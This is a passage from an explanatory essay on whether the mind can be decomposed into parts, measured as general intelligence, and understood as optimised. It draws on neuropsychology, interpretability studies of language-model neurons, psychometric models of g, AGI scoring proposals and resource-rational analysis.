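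Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described the opposite case in 1970. K.F., a man with a head injury, could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, yet he learned lists of words at a normal rate. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, because each patient has lost the ability that the other has kept. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both patients' results. K.F.'s case also cast doubt on the common theory that everything enters long-term memory through a short-term store.

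Two such patients still don't prove that there are two separate components. A camera with its lens jammed at its closest focus can photograph a flower but not a mountain, and one with its lens jammed at its furthest focus can photograph the mountain but not the flower, even though neither camera has separate parts for flowers and mountains.

Something like this happened in an artificial network that David Plaut and Shallice built in the early 1990s to map written words to their meanings. When they damaged one set of connections, the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. Severe damage to a second set made it do worse on concrete words. Some patients show the first pattern and others the second. But the network used both sets of connections for every word. Concrete words depended more on the second set only because Plaut and Shallice had given them richer meanings.

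Anyone who infers how the mind works from brain damage has to assume that removing one part leaves the rest unchanged. Donders made the same assumption when he subtracted one reaction time from another. It is a reasonable approximation if the brain is nearly decomposable. If it isn't, the other parts may start to work differently, and the patient's behaviour won't show what the missing part used to do. A double dissociation is therefore better evidence for separate parts when there is already another reason to believe in them. There are such reasons for the two kinds of memory, including experiments on healthy people.

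### When a part has many uses

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy that scientists adopt before they know whether it will work. They pair it with localisation, finding the physical part that performs each task. Scientists often start by attributing a whole activity to one part. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he attributed the fermentation to a single substance, which he named zymase. Later chemists found that fermentation involves about a dozen steps with different enzymes. The steps depend on one another, because the last one restores a substance that an earlier one uses up.

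Buchner was wrong about zymase, but looking for it led chemists to the real parts. Bechtel and Richardson think the strategy fails when the parts interact so much that what each one does depends mainly on the others. Scientists may still be able to explain such a system, but not by giving each part its own share of the task.

The philosopher Michael Anderson thinks people assign tasks to brain regions in the wrong way. In *Neural Reuse* (2010) he reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. He suggests that evolution and learning mostly reuse existing circuits instead of building a new one for each task.

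Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, is also active in some tasks that don't involve language. In 2006 Russell Poldrack went through 3,222 comparisons from imaging studies. The area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8 per cent). At these rates, if there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is doing a language task, seeing activity in Broca's area raises that probability only to about 69 per cent.

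Reuse counts against Fodor's picture of a part that does only one job, but less clearly against decomposition. The adding circuit in a computer chip may also help it subtract, compare numbers and find addresses in memory, and it is still a separate part. If brain regions are like this, there are parts to find, but psychologists have been naming them after the wrong things. Imaging alone can't settle this, because a region contains many millions of neurons, and different ones might be active in each task.

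### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers already understand, the processor from an old Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The map was accurate enough for a simulated copy to run the original games.

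Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Disabling any one of the other 385 transistors stopped one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to use at that point and another didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to follow the usual reasoning and call a transistor a *Donkey Kong* transistor because disabling it stops only that game.

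They then looked at when each transistor switched on, much as neuroscientists record when a neuron fires. Some switched on more at particular levels of screen brightness, although none of the five they show had a direct role in brightness. Average activity across areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Other analyses correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording thought even these findings did little to explain how the chip processes information.

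The chip does have separate components. Engineering students learn it as a set of registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and a decoder that interprets instructions. The methods failed to reveal that organisation even though it was there. A neuroscientist who finds no clear components in a brain could also be missing ones that exist, and one who finds a tidy dissociation could be misled by the equivalent of a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

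The test is a little unfair to neuropsychology because it checks only whether a game starts, and nobody would diagnose K.F. with such a crude measure. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also warn that brains differ from chips in many ways, but most of the differences they mention, such as noise and the variety of neurons, should make a brain harder to understand.

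### Neurons in artificial networks

Researchers can inspect and alter every number in an artificial network too, but no engineer laid out its parts in advance. A neuron in a language model combines the numbers it receives and passes on another number. Anthropic (2023) described the aim of interpretability research as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, but held that single neurons were the wrong components because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

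The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| cup | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each concept has a different pair of numbers, so the rest of the network can tell them apart. But Neuron 1 changes for all three concepts, so studying it alone would be confusing. If all three appear at once, the numbers cancel to zero and the information is lost, so this method works only when few concepts are present together. On this view, researchers first have to separate the concepts that share neurons, usually by training a second network to find them.

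Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake, and one he had helped to make. In preliminary checks of one open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and they didn't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He also retrained the old image network with modern improvements but no extra neurons or data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99 per cent.

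Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem mixed began with one job that gradually expanded. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the link between "iy" and "do it yourself" looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the step between them. This explanation is plausible, though it also loosens the meaning of "one job". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak responses a researcher includes.

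In their Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an open model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, so it had a consistent role in predicting words even though it didn't represent any one John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

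These results also bear on whether people can change one part without affecting the others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that they could steer a model's behaviour with the outputs of individual neurons about as well as with methods that need special training. They found facts less separable. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to alter many neurons, though most of these had some recognisable connection to the fact.

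### From clean parts to the whole

If most neurons have one describable job, then training can produce understandable parts that nobody designed. That would weaken the argument that only engineered things can be separated into components. It wouldn't show that evolution produced such parts in brains, and most of the work of explaining the network would remain. Every transistor in the Atari chip is of the same simple type, and Jonas and Kording knew exactly how each one behaved, but their methods still didn't allow them to identify an arithmetic unit from that knowledge.

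The number of parts matters too, because nobody could understand a prediction by reading hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions, even if every one were right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied in one model, and its errors in predicting text, by the standard measure, rose by only 2.9 per cent. That suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strongly active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post by inneratom-ai, applies the same limit on errors to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5 per cent against 37.9), but because it has far more neurons, it needed about 286,000 for each word or piece of a word, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest.

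The effects of the parts also have to combine predictably. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) experimented with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change what it does. He found two that each pushed a model towards a different task, but together pushed it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt used an optimising procedure to find them, so such pairs may be rare, but they show that knowing what two changes do separately isn't always enough to predict what they do together.

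This is why Simon wrote that someone who believes in reduction in principle may have to be "a pragmatic holist". He thought the parts and the laws of their interaction determine the whole, but that working out the whole from them can be extremely hard. He judged whether it would be manageable by how strongly the parts affect one another, and a list of what each neuron does doesn't measure that.

An explanation probably needs units between the neuron and the whole network, just as the chip has registers between its transistors and the games it runs. The two groups of features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 are a small example. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to decompose models completely, and now works more on immediate safety problems and on describing models at other levels. His reasons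 are mostly practical, so the change doesn't show that complete decomposition is impossible.

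## Whether intelligence can be measured

It is possible to measure what the mind can do without first identifying its parts. Psychologists have compared people's test scores for more than a century without agreeing on what produces the scores.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. (A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means it is no help.) *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) describes the positive manifold as among the most replicated findings in psychology.

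### How factor analysis extracts g

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Reasoning | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Digit memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Reasoning correlates at 0.63 with arithmetic and 0.54 with digit memory, a ratio of 7 to 6. Vocabulary correlates at 0.56 and 0.48 with the same two tests, also a ratio of 7 to 6. Spearman realised that the ratios would match if every score depended on one common factor plus something peculiar to that test. Each test would then have a loading, which is its correlation with the common factor, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Here the loadings are 0.9 for reasoning,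 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for digit memory, so reasoning and vocabulary correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Someone who has only the correlations can work backwards to the loadings. The square of the reasoning test's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. In real data the ratios match only roughly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best. This method is called factor analysis, and Spearman called the factor g.

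The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in people's scores (strictly, the variance) that g accounts for. In the example, that is 81 per cent for reasoning and 36 per cent for digit memory. Across real intelligence tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*), which leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

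Some tests also correlate with each other more than g predicts. Two vocabulary tests, for example, have more in common than a vocabulary test and a jigsaw. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model accounts for this with a hierarchy that has g at the top. The next level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling. Conway and colleagues think the model describes very well how test scores vary together, but they object to calling it a theory of intelligence, because it doesn't describe what the mind does during a test.

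There is good evidence that g isn't just a quirk of particular tests. It predicts school results, job performance and health. When different researchers build test batteries independently, the versions of g they extract correlate at more than 0.95, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. So psychologists can measure g consistently, but g describes differences between people. If every test required colour vision and everyone's colour vision were equally good, it would contribute nothing to g, even though no one could do the tests without it. A high g loading is therefore no evidence that a test measures some central part of the mind.

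### The same table without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed from 1916 onwards that Spearman's pattern could arise without any single cause. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small elements, which Thomson called bonds. Each bond's strength varies from person to person, independently of the rest, and a test score is the total strength of the bonds the test uses.

1. The reasoning test uses 8,100 of the bonds, picked at random, and the vocabulary test uses 6,400.
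2. By chance, they will share about 81 per cent of 64 per cent of the bonds, which is 5,184.
3. The correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72.

In general, if two tests use fractions *p₁* and *p₂* of *N* bonds, the expected correlation is

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If arithmetic uses 4,900 bonds and digit memory uses 3,600, the model reproduces every number in the table. Factor analysis would extract a perfect single factor from these scores, although none of the bonds affects any other and nothing affects them all. A high g would mean only a large total across the 10,000 bonds.

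Defenders of g reply that Thomson's model differs little from theirs. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that each bond must be able to help with any test, which already makes it a small piece of general ability. The paper also argues that the fraction of bonds a test uses is just its g loading in another form, so Thomson built the pattern into his model and little of it came from chance. Tredoux sees no reason to prefer thousands of small gs to one large one.

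Two models of g fit the correlations between test scores equally well. In one, g is a single thing in the head, and in the other it is a total of separate elements. The correlations therefore can't show which model is true, and finding a single factor doesn't establish that a single thing produces it. The models still differ in what they imply about causes. If g were one thing, such as the speed of nerve signals, improving it should improve performance on every test. If g is a total, the only way to improve it is to improve some of its elements.

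A stronger criticism is that Thomson never explained what the bonds were or how a mind uses them. Tredoux points out that difficult problems often have steps that depend on one another, so extra bonds would be useless unless something organised them. Psychologists have also raised empirical objections. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, mention the finding that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, though the tasks must share many elements. They aren't sure how robust such findings are.

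### Overlapping processes and abilities that help each other

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, replaces the anonymous bonds with processes that psychologists study. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which direct attention, and tests of many kinds need them. In the theory's formula, the probability of answering a question correctly is a product with one term for each kind of process the question needs:

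P = Π eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

Here *s* is a weighted sum of how far the person's abilities of that kind exceed the question's difficulty. Suppose a shape puzzle needs executive and spatial processes, and someone has *s* = 0 for the first and *s* = 2 for the second. The terms are 0.5 and 0.88, and their product, 0.44, is the chance of a right answer. Raising the spatial *s* to 4 increases this only to 0.49, but raising the executive *s* to 2 increases it to 0.78. A weak executive process therefore lowers a person's scores on many different tests, which makes scores correlate even though no single process is used in every test.

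This theory is easier to test than Thomson's, but one test gave it little support. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed results from 237 young adults and separated three executive skills: ignoring distractions, switching between tasks and removing outdated information from memory. Measures specific to these skills had small and inconsistent correlations with fluid reasoning (none stronger than 0.22), whereas general speed had correlations of 0.17 to 0.36, with faster people tending to reason better. This is evidence against those three skills being the main source of the overlap, but it doesn't rule out others. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory hasn't yet specified which executive processes matter.

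In the mutualism model, abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow explanations that improve reasoning, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas and colleagues adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the current level of one ability, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. The sum covers all the other abilities, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

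Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and *M* is 0.2 in both directions. A child with a vocabulary limit of 100 and a reasoning limit of 80 ends up at about 121 and 104. A second child, with limits of 100 for both, ends up at 125 for both, and so has a better vocabulary than the first child despite having the same vocabulary limit. If the two limits are uncorrelated across a population and vary equally, the final abilities still correlate at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.38.

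Gilles Gignac, who defends g, objected that g is already stable at the age of three, whereas under mutualism it should take years to build up. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Training experiments don't settle the matter either. Practice at one task often does little to improve performance on unrelated ones, which is a difficulty for a model in which abilities help each other, but van der Maas and colleagues say that weak links between a few abilities are enough to produce the positive manifold. A defender of g can say that practice improves only the part of a score specific to the test.

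The dispute matters for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. A cost-of-living index summarises many prices but doesn't cause them. Thomson suggested in 1950 that factors might be no more real than such an index, though Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped the remark from his next edition. Van der Maas and colleagues discuss a strict definition under which a test measures an attribute only if differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. If g is an index, no test measures it in that sense, but an IQ score could still be a useful summary and a good predictor.

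### Definitions that don't refer to people

An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age, so it can't easily describe a machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that would apply to anything that acts. Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

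Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which could be a person, a program or a mouse.
- **μ** is an environment that sends the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward is never more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect there.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is small for simple environments.
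- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of each environment, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. A perfect score in one 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 20-bit environments. Legg and Hutter wanted this weighting because an intelligent agent should try simple explanations first.

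Nobody can use the formula to calculate an exact score, because there are infinitely many environments and no algorithm can always find the shortest program for one. *K* also depends on the programming language, so the measurement still depends partly on human choices. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that, for any agent a computer could run, some language puts it near the top of the scale. The formula also counts only reward, so contemplation raises an agent's score only if it eventually leads to more reward.

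The AI researcher François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring achievement at all. A program can play chess superbly because its makers built in a great deal of knowledge or gave it millions of games to practise on. Chollet argued that such skill can be bought, and he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and technical refinements, his formula is roughly

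intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered, priors are the useful knowledge it started with, and experience is the practice it needed. Suppose two people take up a new card game, both starting with knowledge worth 10 games of practice, and one reaches a given standard after 20 games and the other after 200. The first scores (10 + 200) / (10 + 20) = 7 times as high as the second, though they now play equally well.

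The exact version has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's formula, because it also relies on shortest programs. Chollet therefore designed puzzles, called ARC, that require very little knowledge. The solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9 per cent. The model can clearly do the test's tasks, but Chollet's formula also requires the denominator, and the score doesn't show how much similar practice the model had.

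### Scoring a machine part by part

A more practical approach is to borrow the components of intelligence from human tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten components from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, makes each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score, and scores two OpenAI models. Eric Schmidt, whom Carr quoted on Google's "science of measurement", is a co-author.

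| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but couldn't remember what it learned from one conversation to the next, a combination that would be extremely unusual in a healthy person. The components come from studies of how people differ, and a machine's abilities may not divide along the same lines. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 for mathematics as one that was only good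 at calculus.

Adding up the parts is a further choice. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strength make up for a complete failure elsewhere. The alternative is a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The *s*'s are the scores for the *n* components. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalise imbalance more heavily. For scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when *p* is 1, 30 when *p* approaches 0, and 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score to 7 per cent and GPT-5's to 24 per cent.

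This penalises weakness but adds its own arbitrary choices. A score of exactly zero would make some of these averages zero or undefined, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny number. GPT-5 then scores 16 per cent when *p* is 0, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that score. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that GPT-5 scores, depending on the version of the model, on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of Chollet's test. That is weak support, since percentages on different scales can easily be close by coincidence.

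Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after his operation, is a useful test of both methods. His surgeon and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, which is above average. Yet he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. An ordinary average would take at most 10 points off his total for the missing memory, while Fourati's method would remove most of his total. The ordinary average seems closer to what people mean by intelligence, while Fourati's method seems closer to measuring whether someone could cope alone.

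*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Legg, proposes scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties instead of giving them a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An AI system and a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school would take the same unpublished tests, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. The paper illustrates this with three imaginary systems and doesn't score a real one.

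They leave creativity off the list. A common definition requires a creative product to be both new and good, but they point out that judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. They also suggest that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They therefore doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and evaluate it objectively, and propose testing things that contribute to it, such as the ability to produce many different ideas.

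This is a notable concession from people trying to divide intelligence into measurable parts. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and experts can usually tell whether an idea is new. But there is no such check for a poem, and someone who produces many different ideas may not produce a good one.

### Whether the same test measures the same thing

Even a careful test designed for humans may measure something else in a machine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a working-memory test in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes. Each time the player finds the token, it moves to a box it hasn't been in yet, so a good player remembers which boxes are no longer worth opening. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so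 their main difficulty was remembering.

The AI models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from a picture. Adding a written description, which contained no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. A low score meant that a person had forgotten, whereas GPT-5 scored low because it had trouble using what was in the picture. The sample of eleven people was small and newer models may not have this weakness, but the experiment shows why a test that is valid for people needs checking again before anyone uses it on machines.

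The format of a test can also affect scores. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models written versions of a standard reasoning test in which the solver completes a pattern. When the models had to write the answer instead of choosing from eight options, GPT-5's score rose from 54 to 60.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5. The change of format reversed which model scored higher, which shouldn't happen if the test measured only the ability to reason about patterns.

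### A general factor in AI benchmarks

AI companies mostly measure their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Researchers have analysed models' scores as if they came from people taking a battery of tests, and again found a positive manifold. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.82. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first principal component (the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible) accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, well above the usual human figure.

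Krakauer then divided the models by release date and looked at four benchmarks covering knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

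The last two columns contain nearly the same information. If four tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + 3*r*)/4, which is 92.5 per cent when *r* is 0.9. Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when companies began releasing models that specialise in long chains of reasoning, because these gained more in mathematics than in recall.

That is plausible, but it rests on four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few to confirm a second factor. Also, when most models score close to full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are partly luck, which would lower the correlations even if the models' abilities had not changed.

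The high earlier figures also need caution. In a group ranging from toddlers to adults, all test scores would correlate with each other, and even shoe size would predict vocabulary, because both increase with age. AI models differ in a similar way, since later ones are usually larger and better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) finds that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seems mainly to reflect model size. When Kearns included size separately in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining factors were better at predicting scores on new tasks.

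Nobody knows what causes human g, but an AI model's makers choose its size, so researchers can check whether size accounts for the correlations between test scores. Even if it does, a bigger model could score higher because it has acquired more of thousands of separate skills, rather than because one central ability has improved. In Thomson's model, a bigger stock of bonds would likewise raise every score.

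### When people mark the work

A single index can also hide differences in particular skills. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Astra scored 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering alone, so a programmer relying on the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

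Benchmarks vary in quality. Epoch reviewed eight of them in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Benchmark results also may not carry over to real work, because designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark and companies sometimes train their models for the test (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

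Epoch gave models some of its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent, according to Hong and colleagues. In November 2026, Epoch reported on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

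The shortfall may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since all of them came from one employer and the October round had only eleven. Hand marking also depends on what Epoch's staff consider good work. But the tasks required the models to gather context and use tools, as a job does, and a model could lead the benchmark index and still fall short on them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models, which would also make them harder to benchmark.

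## Whether thinking can be optimised

Optimising something means making some quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. The claim that thinking can be optimised could mean that evolution and learning have already optimised it, that intelligence consists in optimising something, or that people think better when someone makes the steps of their thinking more efficient, as Taylor tried to do for machinists' work. Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others. For example, a cat may be close to the best possible hunter of its size without trying to maximise anything, and nobody has used Taylor's methods to make one hunt better.

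### Stopping at good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the action with the highest expected value, which means weighing every possible outcome by its probability. Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that nobody has the time or the mental capacity for this. He suggested that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. For example, someone offered seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second, which pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, without looking at the other five.

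Satisficing sounds like the opposite of optimising, but it can be the best policy if thinking has a price. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists explain behaviour by looking for the mental procedure *h* that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of using it:

h* = argmaxₕ { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }

Here *u* is how good the result is, E means the average over what might happen, and the cost is the time and mental effort the person could have spent on something else. Only procedures a human brain can carry out are candidates.

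Suppose a woman is trying to think of a birthday present. Each idea is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and thinking of each one takes 2 points of effort. If she accepts the first idea worth at least 80, she will need five ideas on average, which takes 10 points of effort. That idea will be worth 90 on average, leaving 80 after subtracting the effort. Taking her first idea, whatever it is, would leave an average of 50 − 2 = 48. Thinking of twenty and choosing the best would get her about 95 but take 40 points of effort, leaving 55.

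No other standard does better than 80. If her standard is *z*, one more idea will improve on *z* by (100 − z)²/200 points on average. The best standard is the one at which this average gain equals the points she loses for each idea. If she loses 8 points per idea, the best standard is 60.

She doesn't have to do this arithmetic, which would itself take effort. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved such problems and left people with simple rules. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths calls it a paradox that psychologists find people disappointingly prone to error while computer scientists admire how efficiently people solve problems. Both could result from simple rules that make good use of limited resources.

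The calculation also works backwards, because for any standard, some penalty per idea makes it the best one. Settling for 60 is optimal if each idea carries a penalty of 8 points, settling for 30 is optimal if the penalty is 24.5, and even always taking the first idea is optimal if the penalty is 50. So unless a psychologist has measured the penalty separately, seeing someone stop at 60 is no evidence that they chose well.

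Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made a similar objection in a commentary published with the article. They noted that the supposed limit is time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory and effort in studies of conversation, and warned that changing it to fit the subject could lead to "just-so" theorising. They prefer to assume that the limit is always on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths largely acknowledge the danger. They write that researchers should ideally measure the limits independently, and otherwise judge a model by whether it predicts things it wasn't built to explain.

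The approach has passed at least one such test. A program searched for the best way to choose between bets when looking up each payoff takes effort. When the stakes were small and one outcome was very likely, it found a strategy that nobody had described before. The strategy was to check only the payoffs for that outcome and stop at the first one that was high enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy on such problems.

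Other results fit the theory less well. In a planning task, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and followed the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they collect more evidence than would maximise their reward. These results show that the theory can fail a test, which is a strength, but they also suggest that minds are only roughly optimised. Replying to their critics, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe the approach as an advance in method. It can be useful as a method even if Brette is right that optimisation is an engineering idea that suits living things badly.

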